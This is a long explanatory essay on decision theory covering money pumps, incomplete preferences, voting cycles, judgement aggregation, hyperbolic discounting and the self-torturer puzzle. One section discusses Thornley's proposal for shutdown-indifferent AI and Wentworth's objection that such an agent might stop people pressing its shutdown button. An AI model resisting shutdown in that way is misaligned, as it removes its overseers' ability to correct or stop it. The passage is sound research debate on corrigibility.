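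Defenders of coherence theorems reply that every theorem has assumptions, so it is misleading to say that no coherence theorems exist. Under the complete class theorem, an agent with complete and transitive preferences must still either maximise expected utility for some set of probabilities or follow a dominated policy.

A theorem about money pumps is also easy to prove directly. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for moving between any two situations, and no series of moves returns it to its starting situation with less money. If it would pay to move from X to Y and from Y to Z, it must demand payment to move from Z back to X, because otherwise the three moves would be a money pump. The theorem rules out cycles but not gaps, because it assumes that the agent can put a price on every move, and an agent with gaps can't always do that.

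Much of this disagreement is about what to call a coherence theorem. Both sides can accept that the theorems don't apply to agents with gaps in their preferences, but they differ on how much that matters. Some defenders argue that anyone who can build a capable agent with gaps and a protective rule could as easily build an equally capable, and probably simpler, agent with complete preferences. That may be a reason to expect complete preferences in practice, but it doesn't show that gaps lead to losses.

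### Committees whose members have vetoes

*Why Subagents?* gives a different account of gaps. Wentworth imagines an agent as a committee that makes a change only if no member objects. One member wants pepperoni on the pizza and doesn't care about mushrooms, and another wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. We can give each pizza one score for each member:

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
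|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

The committee will swap plain cheese for any other pizza, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse, because one member would veto the change. So it keeps whichever topping it gets first, just as the woman keeps whichever job she is offered first if she moves only for something better.

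Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, provided they contain no cycle. The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of members needed to represent them. One member is enough for a complete ranking, but the pizza preferences need two because they contain a gap.

He gives financial markets as a real example. How a market responds to an offer depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which depends on earlier trades. The traders won't spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market can't move to another distribution just because an outsider would prefer it. Two markets with the same prices can therefore behave differently if their histories differ.

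A committee of this kind never moves to something worse, because any member made worse off would veto the change, but it can miss gains. Suppose the woman with A could swap it for B and then B for A+, the job near her family at $60,100. If she gives up a job only for one she prefers, she will refuse B and never get the raise.

### A contract that fills the gap

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members of such a committee would do better if they agreed to give up some of their vetoes. In their example, John and David share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

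| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. They could agree to drop these two vetoes, which would give them a complete shared ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

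Whether both gain depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose they will share 100 pizzas. Twenty times they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and eighty times they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. With no agreement, they eat 20 mushroom pizzas and 80 anchovy pizzas. If both always agree to swap, they eat 20 anchovy and 80 pepperoni, and David is worse off.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this problem with randomization. When the two sign the contract, John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability 1/4. The expected number of anchovy pizzas is then 80, the same as with no agreement, and 20 pepperoni pizzas replace the 20 mushroom ones.

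| Agreement | Expected pizzas | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 mushroom, 80 anchovy | 260 | 120 |
| Both always give way | 20 anchovy, 80 pepperoni | 220 | 260 |
| John gives way, David does with a 1/4 chance | 80 anchovy, 20 pepperoni | 280 | 140 |

Both expect to gain 20 points from the random contract. The method works for any three options where the agent prefers one to another and can't rank the third against either, as in the woman's preferences over A, A− and B. Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern strong incompleteness. If preferences have gaps but no such triple, a utility function can fit them by giving unranked options the same number. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with strongly incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them.

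These are gains on average, and John could lose. If the draw lets David keep his veto, which has a 3/4 chance of happening, they would eat 100 anchovy pizzas and John's total would be 100, down from 120. He would then want to break the contract, so it has to be binding. The two must also agree roughly on how often each offer will come up. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that John and David ignore the future when they consider an offer but plan for it when they sign the contract. This could make sense if a designer or evolution set the preferences in advance. Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch and hope someone will make it rigorous.

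Gaps also cause trouble when an agent judges gambles by each member's expected score. Suppose one outcome is worth 10 to David and 0 to John, another is worth 0 to David and 10 to John, and a third is worth 4 to each. Both would choose a coin toss between the first two over the third, since the toss has an expected score of 5 for each of them. But one of them would rather have the third outcome whichever way the coin lands. So the committee prefers the coin toss to the third outcome, even though it prefers neither possible result of the toss to that outcome.

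*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that an agent whose preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of options must violate either the Independence axiom of expected utility theory or a principle called Negative Dominance. Under Negative Dominance, an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Violating one of these principles doesn't by itself make the agent exploitable.

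### Petersen's rule

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) rejects the claim that strongly incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable at that point and follows any that was not worse than another of these plans at an earlier point.

When the recruiter offers B and then A−, the woman has three plans: keep A, take B and stay there, or take B and then A−. The third is worse than the first, so she rules it out at the start and doesn't reconsider it once she has B. If the recruiter offers B and then A+ instead, keeping A is worse than going on to A+, so she won't keep A. This table compares where different ways of choosing can lead her:

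| How she chooses | B, then A− | B, then A+ | Precaution Money Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps what she has unless offered something she prefers | A | A | A |
| Judges each offer alone and picks arbitrarily if she can't rank it | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ | A, B or B− |
| Looks ahead cautiously and ignores past options | A | B or A+ | A− |
| Follows Petersen's rule | A or B | B or A+ | A or B |

Only Petersen's rule avoids a dominated result in every column. Petersen says Wentworth and Lorell reach their conclusion because their agent looks just one step ahead and gives up what it has only for something it prefers. The second column shows that this agent misses the raise because of how it chooses, even though its gaps are the same.

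Petersen proves that agents following the rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. Their preferences don't have to be fully transitive, but they must stay the same throughout and contain no loop in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. If the agent is uncertain about future events, picking the best plan at each step works as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. A sophisticated agent, which foresees its own later choices, doesn't need that condition. When an agent doesn't know what options are coming, Petersen guarantees only that it will do as well as its knowledge allows.

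### Does the agent end up acting as if it had no gaps?

Petersen's rule appears to have a drawback. If an agent always takes into account what it has turned down, its past choices might gradually settle every comparison, until it behaved as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling. Trammelling matters for the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to build AI systems that have no preference between being shut down at one time and at another. Such a system would have no reason to use resources to prevent or cause its own shutdown. If the gaps in its preferences disappeared in practice, it might start using resources in this way.

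Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs when the agent knows what choices it will face. The rule never rules out a final outcome that was acceptable at the start. Imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it preferred hay. It could just as well have gone to the water, and it might do so next time.

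In the discussion of Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that this just moves the trammelling to the beginning. The agent picks a plan and then acts as if it had the complete preferences that fit the plan. If the plan involved leaving the shutdown button unpressed, the agent might stop people from pressing it. Petersen agreed that having several acceptable plans isn't enough to make an AI system safe to shut down, and said that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements for that reason.

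Another commenter used the case in which B leads to A+. An agent that follows the rule will always give up A for B at the first step, although it can't rank them. It will therefore deliberately trade between options it can't rank when doing so leads to something better. Petersen replied that the agent may still end up with either B or A+, so it has no reason to favour one over the other. Petersen is asking which final outcomes remain acceptable, while the critics are asking what the agent will do along the way, including what it will give up to get there.

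Trammelling can occur when an agent discovers options that it hadn't imagined. Suppose the woman chooses B over A, expecting no further offers, and the recruiter then offers her A−. She has to refuse to avoid ending up with something worse than A, so she would always act as if she preferred B to A−, though she still can't rank them.

Petersen shows that this effect has limits, at least when outcomes don't depend on chance. If the surprise is only a new route to options the agent already knew about, no trammelling occurs. If the options themselves are new, the result depends on whether they fall into separate classes, where the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two in different classes. If they do, the best options in each class always remain open to the agent, so with two classes, at least two options stay open however many choices it has made.

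This condition suits an agent whose preference gaps remain however much an option improves, but not the woman with two job offers. She would surely prefer the job abroad at $200,000 to both of the $60,000 jobs, though she can't rank those two against each other. So her options don't fall into separate classes. Petersen has another result that doesn't need classes, but it covers only options to which the agent prefers nothing else. If a job could always pay more, the result wouldn't cover any job.

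She could therefore turn down a series of surprise offers of jobs near her family and seem to have come to prefer living abroad. The recruiter could test this by offering her the original job, A, again. The rule allows her to accept, since A is no worse than anything she has turned down, and she might well do so.

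## Can a small inconsistency spread to everything an agent does?

Mr. S. was inconsistent about three university posts, and the woman with two job offers had a gap in her preferences between only two options. However, agents can usually exchange one thing for another, so a fault in one comparison may affect many others. Arguments about prices, majority votes and linked decisions suggest that a local contradiction can spread to almost everything an agent does. But each argument relies on conditions that real agents often don't meet.

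### Two prices for an apple

In *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less?*, Katja Grace imagines an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. Suppose it accepts any trade it considers even. It will sell an apple for $1 and buy one for $2, losing $1 a round, but it will also buy at $1 and sell at $2, gaining $1 a round. If it starts with four apples, it can sell them for $1 each and spend the $4 on two apples at $2 each. It has then swapped four apples for two through trades it considered even.

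Trades like these can take the agent to any whole number of apples and dollars, if it can borrow along the way. Let *x* be the number of apples it sells for $1 and *y* the number it sells for $2, with negative numbers for purchases. It loses x + y apples and gains x + 2y dollars. To change its holding by *a* apples and *m* dollars, it therefore needs

x = −2a − m and y = a + m.

For example, suppose the agent goes from four apples to one apple and $2. Then *a* is −3 and *m* is 2, so *x* is 4 and *y* is −1, which means the agent sells four apples for $1 each and buys one back for $2.

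An agent might refuse trades it considers even, but a trader can get round this by improving each offer by a cent. If the agent values an apple at both $2 and $1, it should be glad to buy one for $1.99 and sell one for $1.01. So it prefers the apple to $1.99, $1.99 to $1.01, and $1.01 to the apple. This is a preference cycle, and the trader makes 98 cents a round. One cent is enough to make this agent buy or sell, whichever the trader wants, whereas an extra $100 didn't settle the choice for the woman with two job offers.

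The contradiction spreads to other goods because they have prices too. If the agent values a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth one apple at one rate and two at the other. A trader could buy the agent's house for $200,000 and then win the money back by trading apples with the agent. Grace concludes that an agent with one such fault is implicitly indifferent between everything, but suspects that the fault could sometimes stay within a limited region.

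Grace compares this to the rule in logic that a contradiction implies everything. Suppose someone believes both that a shop is open and that it is not open. If the shop is open, then "the shop is open or the moon is made of cheese" is true, since an "or" statement needs only one true part. But the shop is not open, so the other part must be true, and the moon is made of cheese. The same steps would prove any other claim.

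Some logics, called paraconsistent, block this argument, often at the last step. If a statement can be both true and false, the "or" statement may be true because the shop is open, even though the shop is also not open, so nothing follows about the moon. People seem to reason more like this. Grace remarks that slightly inconsistent people don't think they believe everything, and slightly incoherent people don't think they are indifferent between everything.

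An agent can similarly block the trades by refusing to exchange some goods. One reply to Grace's post compares the case to sacred values, which people won't trade for ordinary goods. If the agent won't sell its house at any price, the two apple prices can't make it lose the house. Trading in only one direction also helps. An agent that buys medicine but never sells it may lose the money it would have spent on medicine, but it keeps the medicine it has.

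Another reply describes a loop that might stay small. Someone offered plates as a prize might prefer five lovely plates and ten ugly ones to the five lovely plates alone, because there are more plates. The same person might prefer five decent plates to the mixed set, because their average quality is higher, and five lovely plates to five decent ones. If this person would trade any of these sets for a bicycle, but never a bicycle for plates, the bicycle is outside the loop, because no series of acceptable trades leads from it back to the plates. Money is harder to keep out of the loop, since a trader can add a small fee to any swap.

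Even without such barriers, the damage takes time. The apple agent loses only $1 a round, so it would take 200,000 rounds to lose the price of the house. If it makes one trade a week, it can lose about $26 a year. The two prices make every holding reachable in principle, but how far the agent moves depends on how often it trades and how far apart the prices are.

### Majority votes inside one agent

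The apple agent makes an identifiable mistake by having two prices for one thing. But an agent can have cyclic preferences even when every part of it is coherent. The committee in the last section, whose members had vetoes, had gaps in its preferences but no cycles. A committee that decides by majority can have cycles, as the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785.

Suppose three people are choosing a flat to share. One cares only about the rent, one about the commute and one about the size. They rank three flats as follows:

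| Concern | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | X | Y | Z |
| Commute | Y | Z | X |
| Size | Z | X | Y |

Flat X beats flat Y by two votes to one, Y beats flat Z by two to one, and Z beats X by two to one. Whichever flat the three voters choose, two of them would prefer a different one.

The same table could describe one person who has all three concerns and picks whichever flat is better on two of them. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) studied individuals weighing three criteria and argued from experimental evidence that in many economic situations, utility theory can't describe people's preferences even approximately. Counting criteria ignores how much better one flat is than another on each. Trading off the three concerns at fixed rates, like the tenant's $4 a minute, would remove the cycle.

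### How a majority can end up anywhere

Condorcet's loop contains three options. When the options form a continuous range, the loop can grow to include nearly all of them. Suppose an agent has three parts and must choose a point on a plane, where each direction stands for some feature of the outcome. Part 1's ideal point is (0, 0), part 2's is (4, 0) and part 3's is (2, 3.46), so the ideals form a triangle with equal sides. Each part prefers points nearer its own ideal, and the agent moves whenever at least two parts are in favour. It starts at (2, 1.15), the centre of the triangle, and gets three proposals in turn:

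| Position | Distance from part 1's ideal | From part 2's | From part 3's | Parts in favour of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.15) | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.31 | (start) |
| (2, −0.5) | 2.06 | 2.06 | 3.96 | 1 and 2 |
| (−1.4, 1.5) | 2.05 | 5.60 | 3.92 | 1 and 3 |
| (5.4, 5.4) | 7.64 | 5.58 | 3.91 | 2 and 3 |

Two parts gain from each move, but all three are worse off at the end than at the start. Their preferences don't change, and each part always votes for what it prefers.

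Each proposal comes from reflecting the agent's position in the line through two parts' ideals. The mirror image is exactly as far from both ideals as the agent is now, so a point just short of it is slightly better for both parts. They can outvote the remaining part, which may lose a great deal. Repeating this process takes the agent further out. From (5.4, 5.4), for instance, parts 1 and 2 would vote to move to (5.4, −5.3), which is 9.4 from part 3's ideal.

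If someone proposed returning to the start instead, all three parts would agree, and the agent would have gone in a circle. The same proposals could then send it round again. If nobody makes that proposal, the agent stays wherever the series of offers left it. So the same preferences can produce either cycling or path-dependent wandering.

Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that this example is typical for voters who judge options by distance. If every point loses to some other point, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to almost any two points under much weaker assumptions. The extension requires only that each voter's preferences fit a continuous utility function and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore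 get nearly any outcome, and McKelvey notes that this includes outcomes that every voter likes less than some alternative.

### When the disagreement is small

An unbeaten point prevents this, but it requires a rare arrangement of ideals. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, explain the condition using median lines, which have no more than half of the voters' ideals on either side. A point is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. With three parts, the ideals must therefore lie on one straight line. If part 3's ideal were (2, 0), midway between the other two, that point would beat every alternative. But moving that ideal slightly, to (2, 0.1), would leave no point unbeaten and make the whole plane one loop, so votes could lead the agent anywhere on it.

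The number of votes needed depends on how far the parts are from having an unbeaten point. Voting theorists measure this with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. A proposal always loses if it is farther from the yolk's centre than the current position by more than twice the yolk's radius. In the original example the yolk has a radius of 1.15, so one vote can move the agent at most 2.31 units farther out, and getting 100 units from the centre takes at least 44 votes. With part 3's ideal at (2, 0.1), the radius is only 0.05, and getting that far takes more than 1,000 votes.

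Feld and colleagues conclude that moving a majority away from the centre typically takes an impractically long agenda or wild swings back and forth. Their detailed argument assumes that voters judge options by distance, but they expect the general point to hold more widely.

*Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences* (Feld and Grofman, 1990) applies the same geometry to one person. Feld and Grofman suppose that a person has several perspectives, each with its own ideal, and prefers whichever option is closer to a majority of these ideals. Such a person can have cyclic preferences, but only among options in certain positions. Three options that form an equilateral triangle can be in a cycle only if the triangle's centre is within two radii of the person's own centre. If one option is much closer to the person's centre than another, the person will always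 prefer it. Feld and Grofman compare this to tennis rankings, where we wouldn't expect the top player to beat number 50, number 50 to beat number 100, and number 100 to beat the top player.

### Rules that keep a majority in place

McKelvey's result also assumes that the person setting the agenda knows every voter's preferences and that voters act on tiny differences. In the example, part 1 gains only about 0.01 from the second move. If it ignored gains that small, the move would fail and the agenda setter would have to take shorter steps.

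The order of voting matters too. Under normal parliamentary procedure in Britain and America, the existing policy enters the last vote. If the agent followed this rule, the last vote would be between (5.4, 5.4) and the starting point, (2, 1.15), and (5.4, 5.4) would lose by three votes to none. The agenda setter could then reach only outcomes that a majority prefers to the starting point.

Even without that rule, foresight gives some protection if the agenda setter announces the whole agenda in advance. Feld and colleagues describe a 1984 result by Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast about voters who know one another's preferences and vote with later rounds in mind. These voters never choose a point that the existing policy "covers". Point A covers point B if A beats B, beats everything B beats, and beats or ties with everything B ties with. In the example, the start covers (5.4, 5.4) because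 every part prefers the start, so voters with foresight would never choose (5.4, 5.4), though a myopic majority can still end up there.

Cycles can't arise if the options lie on a line and every voter has single-peaked preferences, meaning that each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. If three flatmates want the heating at 18, 20 and 23 degrees, 20 beats every other setting because two of them would vote against anything lower and two against anything higher.

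An agent can get some of this benefit by deciding one feature at a time. *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) considers this rule. In the triangle example, the parts want 0, 4 and 2 for the first coordinate, so 2 wins. For the second, they want 0, 0 and 3.46, so 0 wins. The agent would settle at (2, 0). Some points would beat (2, 0) in a direct vote, but they all require changing both coordinates at once, which the rule forbids.

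### What happened in real committees

Fiorina and Plott (1978) tested whether real committees behave as chaotically as the theory allows in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*. Palfrey (2014) reports in *Experiments in Political Economy* that they set up 65 committees of five people, and each committee had to choose a point on a grid drawn on a blackboard. The chosen point determined how much money each member earned. A different point paid each member the most, and members weren't allowed to tell each other the amounts.

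Every committee started at a point that paid all its members poorly. Any member could propose a different point, which replaced the current one if a majority voted for it. This continued until a majority voted to adjourn. Fiorina and Plott chose the payments so that some committees had a point that no other point could beat in a majority vote, which game theorists call the core, and others had none.

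In one series of 40 committees with a core, seven chose it exactly. In another series of ten, three did, and the average outcome across the ten was (60, 72), close to the core at (61, 69). For the remaining committees, Fiorina and Plott moved one member's ideal slightly, which removed the core. According to McKelvey's theorem, almost any outcome was now possible, but the outcomes still clustered much as before. They varied less than half as much as those of the poorly paid committees in the first series, which had a core. So a small change in preferences had a small effect on what people did.

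The outcomes depended on the stopping rule as well as the preferences. An earlier experiment by other researchers had ended as soon as one proposal defeated five others. In 17 of the 40 committees in the first series, a proposal defeated five others but was not the final decision. Fiorina and Plott point out that those 17 outcomes would have been different under the earlier rule if the members had voted the same way.

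Researchers disagree about why outcomes cluster, and fairness is one possible explanation. Palfrey describes an experiment by Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller in which the core differed from the fair outcome, which gave everyone a reasonable payment. Committees chose the fair outcome eight times out of ten. The University of Cologne's *New article in Journal of Experimental Political Science* describes later experiments that varied how fair the options were and also supported this explanation.

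But Stephen Salant and Eban Goodstein could explain Eavey and Miller's result without assuming that members cared about fairness. They assumed instead that members ignore gains below some threshold, estimated that threshold from their own experiment, and applied it to the earlier data. With that threshold, only the core and the fair outcome were stable in Eavey and Miller's experiment.

Foresight may also contribute. *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (Bianco, Lynch and colleagues, 2008) reports experiments with groups of five and 35 people. The outcomes were overwhelmingly in or near the uncovered set. An option is in this set if no other option both beats it and beats everything it beats. This result fits voters who look ahead, but Palfrey notes that when there is no core, the uncovered set often includes a large share of the reasonable outcomes, so many different theories would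 predict the same result.

Even when a core exists, a committee may not choose it. *Experiments on the Core* (1981) reports on committees that held open discussions and whose choices depended on more than whether a core existed.

Fiorina and Plott's committees each made a single decision. Hersch and Houser, in *From Models to Experiments; James Buchanan and Charles Plott*, quote Fiorina and Plott acknowledging that committees might act differently if each decision were part of a longer series. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) tested this by having committees make several decisions with fixed preferences. The outcomes moved away from the core over the experiment. Whether a core existed made no noticeable difference to behaviour, so majority cycles are unlikely to explain the movement. In studies of drift, a steady movement in outcomes therefore doesn't by itself show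 that preferences have changed or that a cycle is driving it.

### When one decision limits the next

A majority can also contradict itself about what is true or what to do. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. They agree that this requires a valid contract and a breach of it, but they disagree about the facts:

| Judge | Valid contract? | Breach? | Damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
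| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both requirements and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is called the discursive dilemma, or the doctrinal paradox.

A body that votes on such questions over several months can build up commitments that it can't keep. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, gives the example of a government with three members. The members all agree that the government can increase two of its three budgets without raising taxes, but not all three budgets.

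| Member | Spend more on education? | On health care? | On defence? | Raise taxes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the government follows the majority on every question, it promises three spending increases that it can't pay for. List supposes that the government avoids this by treating earlier decisions as binding and overruling any later vote that conflicts with them. If it votes on taxes first, it rules out a tax rise, approves more money for education and health care, and then has to reject the increase for defence. If it votes on taxes last, it has already approved all three increases and has to raise taxes. Every member opposes a tax rise, so a series of majority decisions has led to something nobody wanted, as in the triangle example.

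One person can have the same problem. In another of List's examples, a man believes young people should be free to plan their own lives after school, and that compulsory national service is therefore unjustified. He also believes national service reduces youth crime, and that this would justify it. If he considers freedom first, he rejects national service and later has to deny that reducing crime would justify it. If he considers crime first, he accepts national service and has to give up his belief in young people's freedom. He starts with the same beliefs in both cases, and each step of his reasoning is valid.

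List proves that the order in which an agent considers claims can lead it to accept a claim in one case and its negation in another. This can happen exactly when one consistent group of its initial views implies the claim and another consistent group implies its negation. A single person can avoid this by having consistent views and accepting whatever follows from them.

A group can't always keep its judgements consistent, even if all its members are consistent. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) discuss their earlier proof that no procedure meeting certain minimal conditions always produces consistent collective judgements. In List's version for a series of decisions, the order will sometimes affect the outcome if the members can hold any consistent views, all their votes count equally, and the group must decide every question. The group can avoid this problem by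 letting a single member decide everything or by relying on its members' views being similar enough.

The order of decisions can change the result only within limits. *The Condorcet set* identifies which combinations of decisions some order of majority votes could produce, and uses their number to measure how much the order could matter. In the government example, the four questions have 15 consistent combinations of answers, but the 24 possible orders lead to only four of them, because the government always follows the majority on the first three questions it decides and overrules it on the last.

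The contradiction also doesn't spread to unrelated questions. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, but List's condition uses only consistent groups of views, so the conflict over spending doesn't have this effect. If the same government also voted on lowering the voting age, the result wouldn't depend on when it held the vote.

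## What happens when an agent's preferences change with the moment of choice?

Someone might plan at night to get up at six, then prefer to sleep in when six o'clock comes. Economists usually explain such reversals by discounting, which means giving a reward less weight the longer the wait for it. Some forms of discounting let an agent keep to its plans, but others lead it to abandon them even when nothing unexpected happens.

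### Why only exponential discounting keeps plans stable

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) considered a person spreading a fixed stock of consumption over time. Her tastes stay the same and she knows exactly what is coming. She weights the satisfaction she expects on each date according to how far off the date is, and picks the plan with the highest total. Strotz asked whether she would still choose the rest of that plan if she reconsidered it later.

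Let w(d) be the weight she gives to something *d* days away. Today, she compares day 30 with day 31 using w(30) and w(31). When day 30 arrives, she compares the same two dates using w(0) and w(1). She makes the same trade-off both times only if

w(31) / w(30) = w(1) / w(0).

The same must hold for every pair of dates and every moment at which she might reconsider, so each extra day of delay must multiply the weight by the same number *k*. This gives w(d) = kᵈ, which is called exponential discounting. In Strotz's model, it is the only weighting by distance in time that guarantees she will keep to her plans.

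An exponential discounter can still be very impatient. If *k* is 0.6, a reward of 15 on day 31 is worth 9 on day 30, so she prefers a reward of 10 on day 30. But she has the same preference a month ahead, so she never changes her mind. Dates can also matter for their own sake. Strotz might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason doesn't grow stronger as the day approaches.

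### When anything delayed counts half

Suppose instead that an agent gives full weight to what it gets today and half weight to anything later, however much later. It has to choose between 10 on day 30 and 15 on day 31.

| When it compares them | 10 on day 30 | 15 on day 31 | It prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month ahead | 5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| On day 30 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |

The extra day doesn't change the weights from a month away, but on day 30 it halves the value of the later reward. The agent would keep to its plan if the later reward were more than twice the earlier one.

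On day 30, a myopic agent, which judges each choice alone, takes the 10. So does a sophisticated agent, which foresees its own later choices, unless it has acted in advance to prevent this. A month earlier, it would pay up to 2.5 for a binding commitment to wait for the later reward. On day 30, it would pay up to 2.5 to be released. If someone sold both the commitment and the release, an agent that hadn't foreseen the second sale could pay 2 for each and end up with the 10 it could have taken without paying anything. A resolute agent, which keeps to a plan made earlier, would wait for the 15 without a binding commitment.

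Foresight makes more difference when the agent can choose when to act. Suppose it has to write a report by Saturday. Writing takes 10 points of effort on the day the agent does it. The benefit comes months later, and is 42 points if the agent writes the report on Monday and 4 points less for each day it waits. On Monday, the agent halves whatever comes after that day, so writing the report at once is worth 42/2 − 10 = 11, and leaving it until Tuesday is worth 38/2 − 10/2 = 14.

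| Day | Eventual payoff | Value that day of writing today | Value that day of writing tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 42 | 11 | 14 |
| Tuesday | 38 | 9 | 12 |
| Wednesday | 34 | 7 | 10 |
| Thursday | 30 | 5 | 8 |
| Friday | 26 | 3 | 6 |
| Saturday | 22 | 1 | (too late) |

The myopic agent compares today with tomorrow, puts the report off every day, and writes it on Saturday for 22 points. Strotz called this the "mañana effect". An agent that can commit to a day on Monday chooses Tuesday and gets 38 points.

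The sophisticated agent works back from Saturday, when it would write the report. On Friday and Thursday it would rather wait for Saturday, which is worth 6 on either day. On Wednesday, waiting would again mean writing on Saturday, which is worth 6, less than the 7 it gets from writing at once. So it writes the report on Wednesday and gets 34. Strotz called this consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow.

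### Ainslie's bargaining motives

The half-weight rule simplifies discounting to one sudden drop. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that discounting follows a hyperbola, in which value is inversely proportional to delay. In a simple version, a reward of *A* after *d* days is worth *A*/(1 + *d*). The reward of 15 looks better through day 28, the two are worth the same on day 29, and the reward of 10 looks better on day 30.

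According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Breakdown of Will*, Ainslie sees the will as "a bargaining situation" among interests that arise at different times. The interest in waiting for the reward of 15 dominates for most of the month, and the interest in taking the reward of 10 dominates only when that reward is close. In *Précis of Breakdown of Will*, Ainslie (2005) contrasts his account with conventional theories, which assume that a governing faculty, such as the ego, discounts the future exponentially and sometimes loses control to impulses.

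An agent can act on its long-term interest by committing early or by treating each choice as a precedent. Suppose the choice between 10 and 15 recurs every month. Under the half-weight rule, if the agent considers only the current choice on day 30, giving in is worth 10 and waiting is worth 7.5. If it expects its next two choices to follow this one, giving in is worth 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 and waiting is worth 7.5 × 3 = 22.5, so it prefers to wait. A single lapse can do lasting damage, because it gives the agent less reason to expect to wait next time.

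Ainslie bases this account on experiments with people and animals. According to *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2006), these experiments have repeatedly found that a hyperbola describes spontaneous choices better than an exponential curve. They have also found three effects that the hyperbola implies: subjects switch to the smaller reward as it gets close, commit themselves early to prevent this, and are less impulsive when they choose for a whole series at once.

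This evidence supports the discount curve more directly than it supports the bargaining. The half-weight rule would also produce switching and early commitment. It would produce the effect of choosing for a whole series too, because waiting has the higher total in the sums above with or without bargaining. Ainslie also claims that people who face such choices one at a time can get the same benefit by treating each as a test case.

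### The self-torturer

An agent can also abandon its original aims when its preferences don't depend on the date. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0, which is off, to 1000, which is excruciating. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he may try all the settings, and then he decides whether to move up by one. Each move earns him $10,000, but he can never go back down permanently.

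At every setting, he prefers the next one up, because it feels the same and pays more. But he prefers setting 0 to setting 1000, where he would have $10 million and be in agony, so his preferences form a cycle. If he follows them week by week, he ends up in so much pain that he would give back all the money to escape it.

The self-torturer is a better model of gradual drift than the money pump. Mr. S. lost money to a trader who knew his preferences and made offers in the right order, and he ended up back in his old post. The self-torturer ends up far from where he started, even though he is better off in some way after every step, and his steps come in order because the pain builds up.

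The same problem arises in everyday life without anyone making offers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) quotes Quinn's example of eating, where one more bite gives pleasure and won't make anyone look fatter, but very many bites will. Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* describes someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web. One more second never matters, but enough of them will leave the memo unfinished. In *The Problem of Self-Torture* (2015), White considers such situations common.

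An agent can avoid this slide by foreseeing its own later choices. Suppose that from setting 300 upwards, the man would refuse a jump of 100 settings or more but accept any smaller one. At 900, he knows that if he moves up at all he will go on to 1000, because fewer than 100 settings will remain. He therefore stops at 900. By the same reasoning, he would stop at 800 to avoid ending up at 900, and so on down to 300. If he prefers any setting in the 300s to every lower one, he goes up to 300 and stops. He would rather be at 301, but he knows that from there he would continue to 400.

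The stopping point is partly an accident, because adding 50 settings to the dial would move it to 350. It also depends on his knowing what is coming. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine an amnesiac who forgets the earlier steps, thinks an injury is causing his pain, and doesn't expect another offer. Each of his choices seems reasonable, but he ends up in agony.

### Where should he stop?

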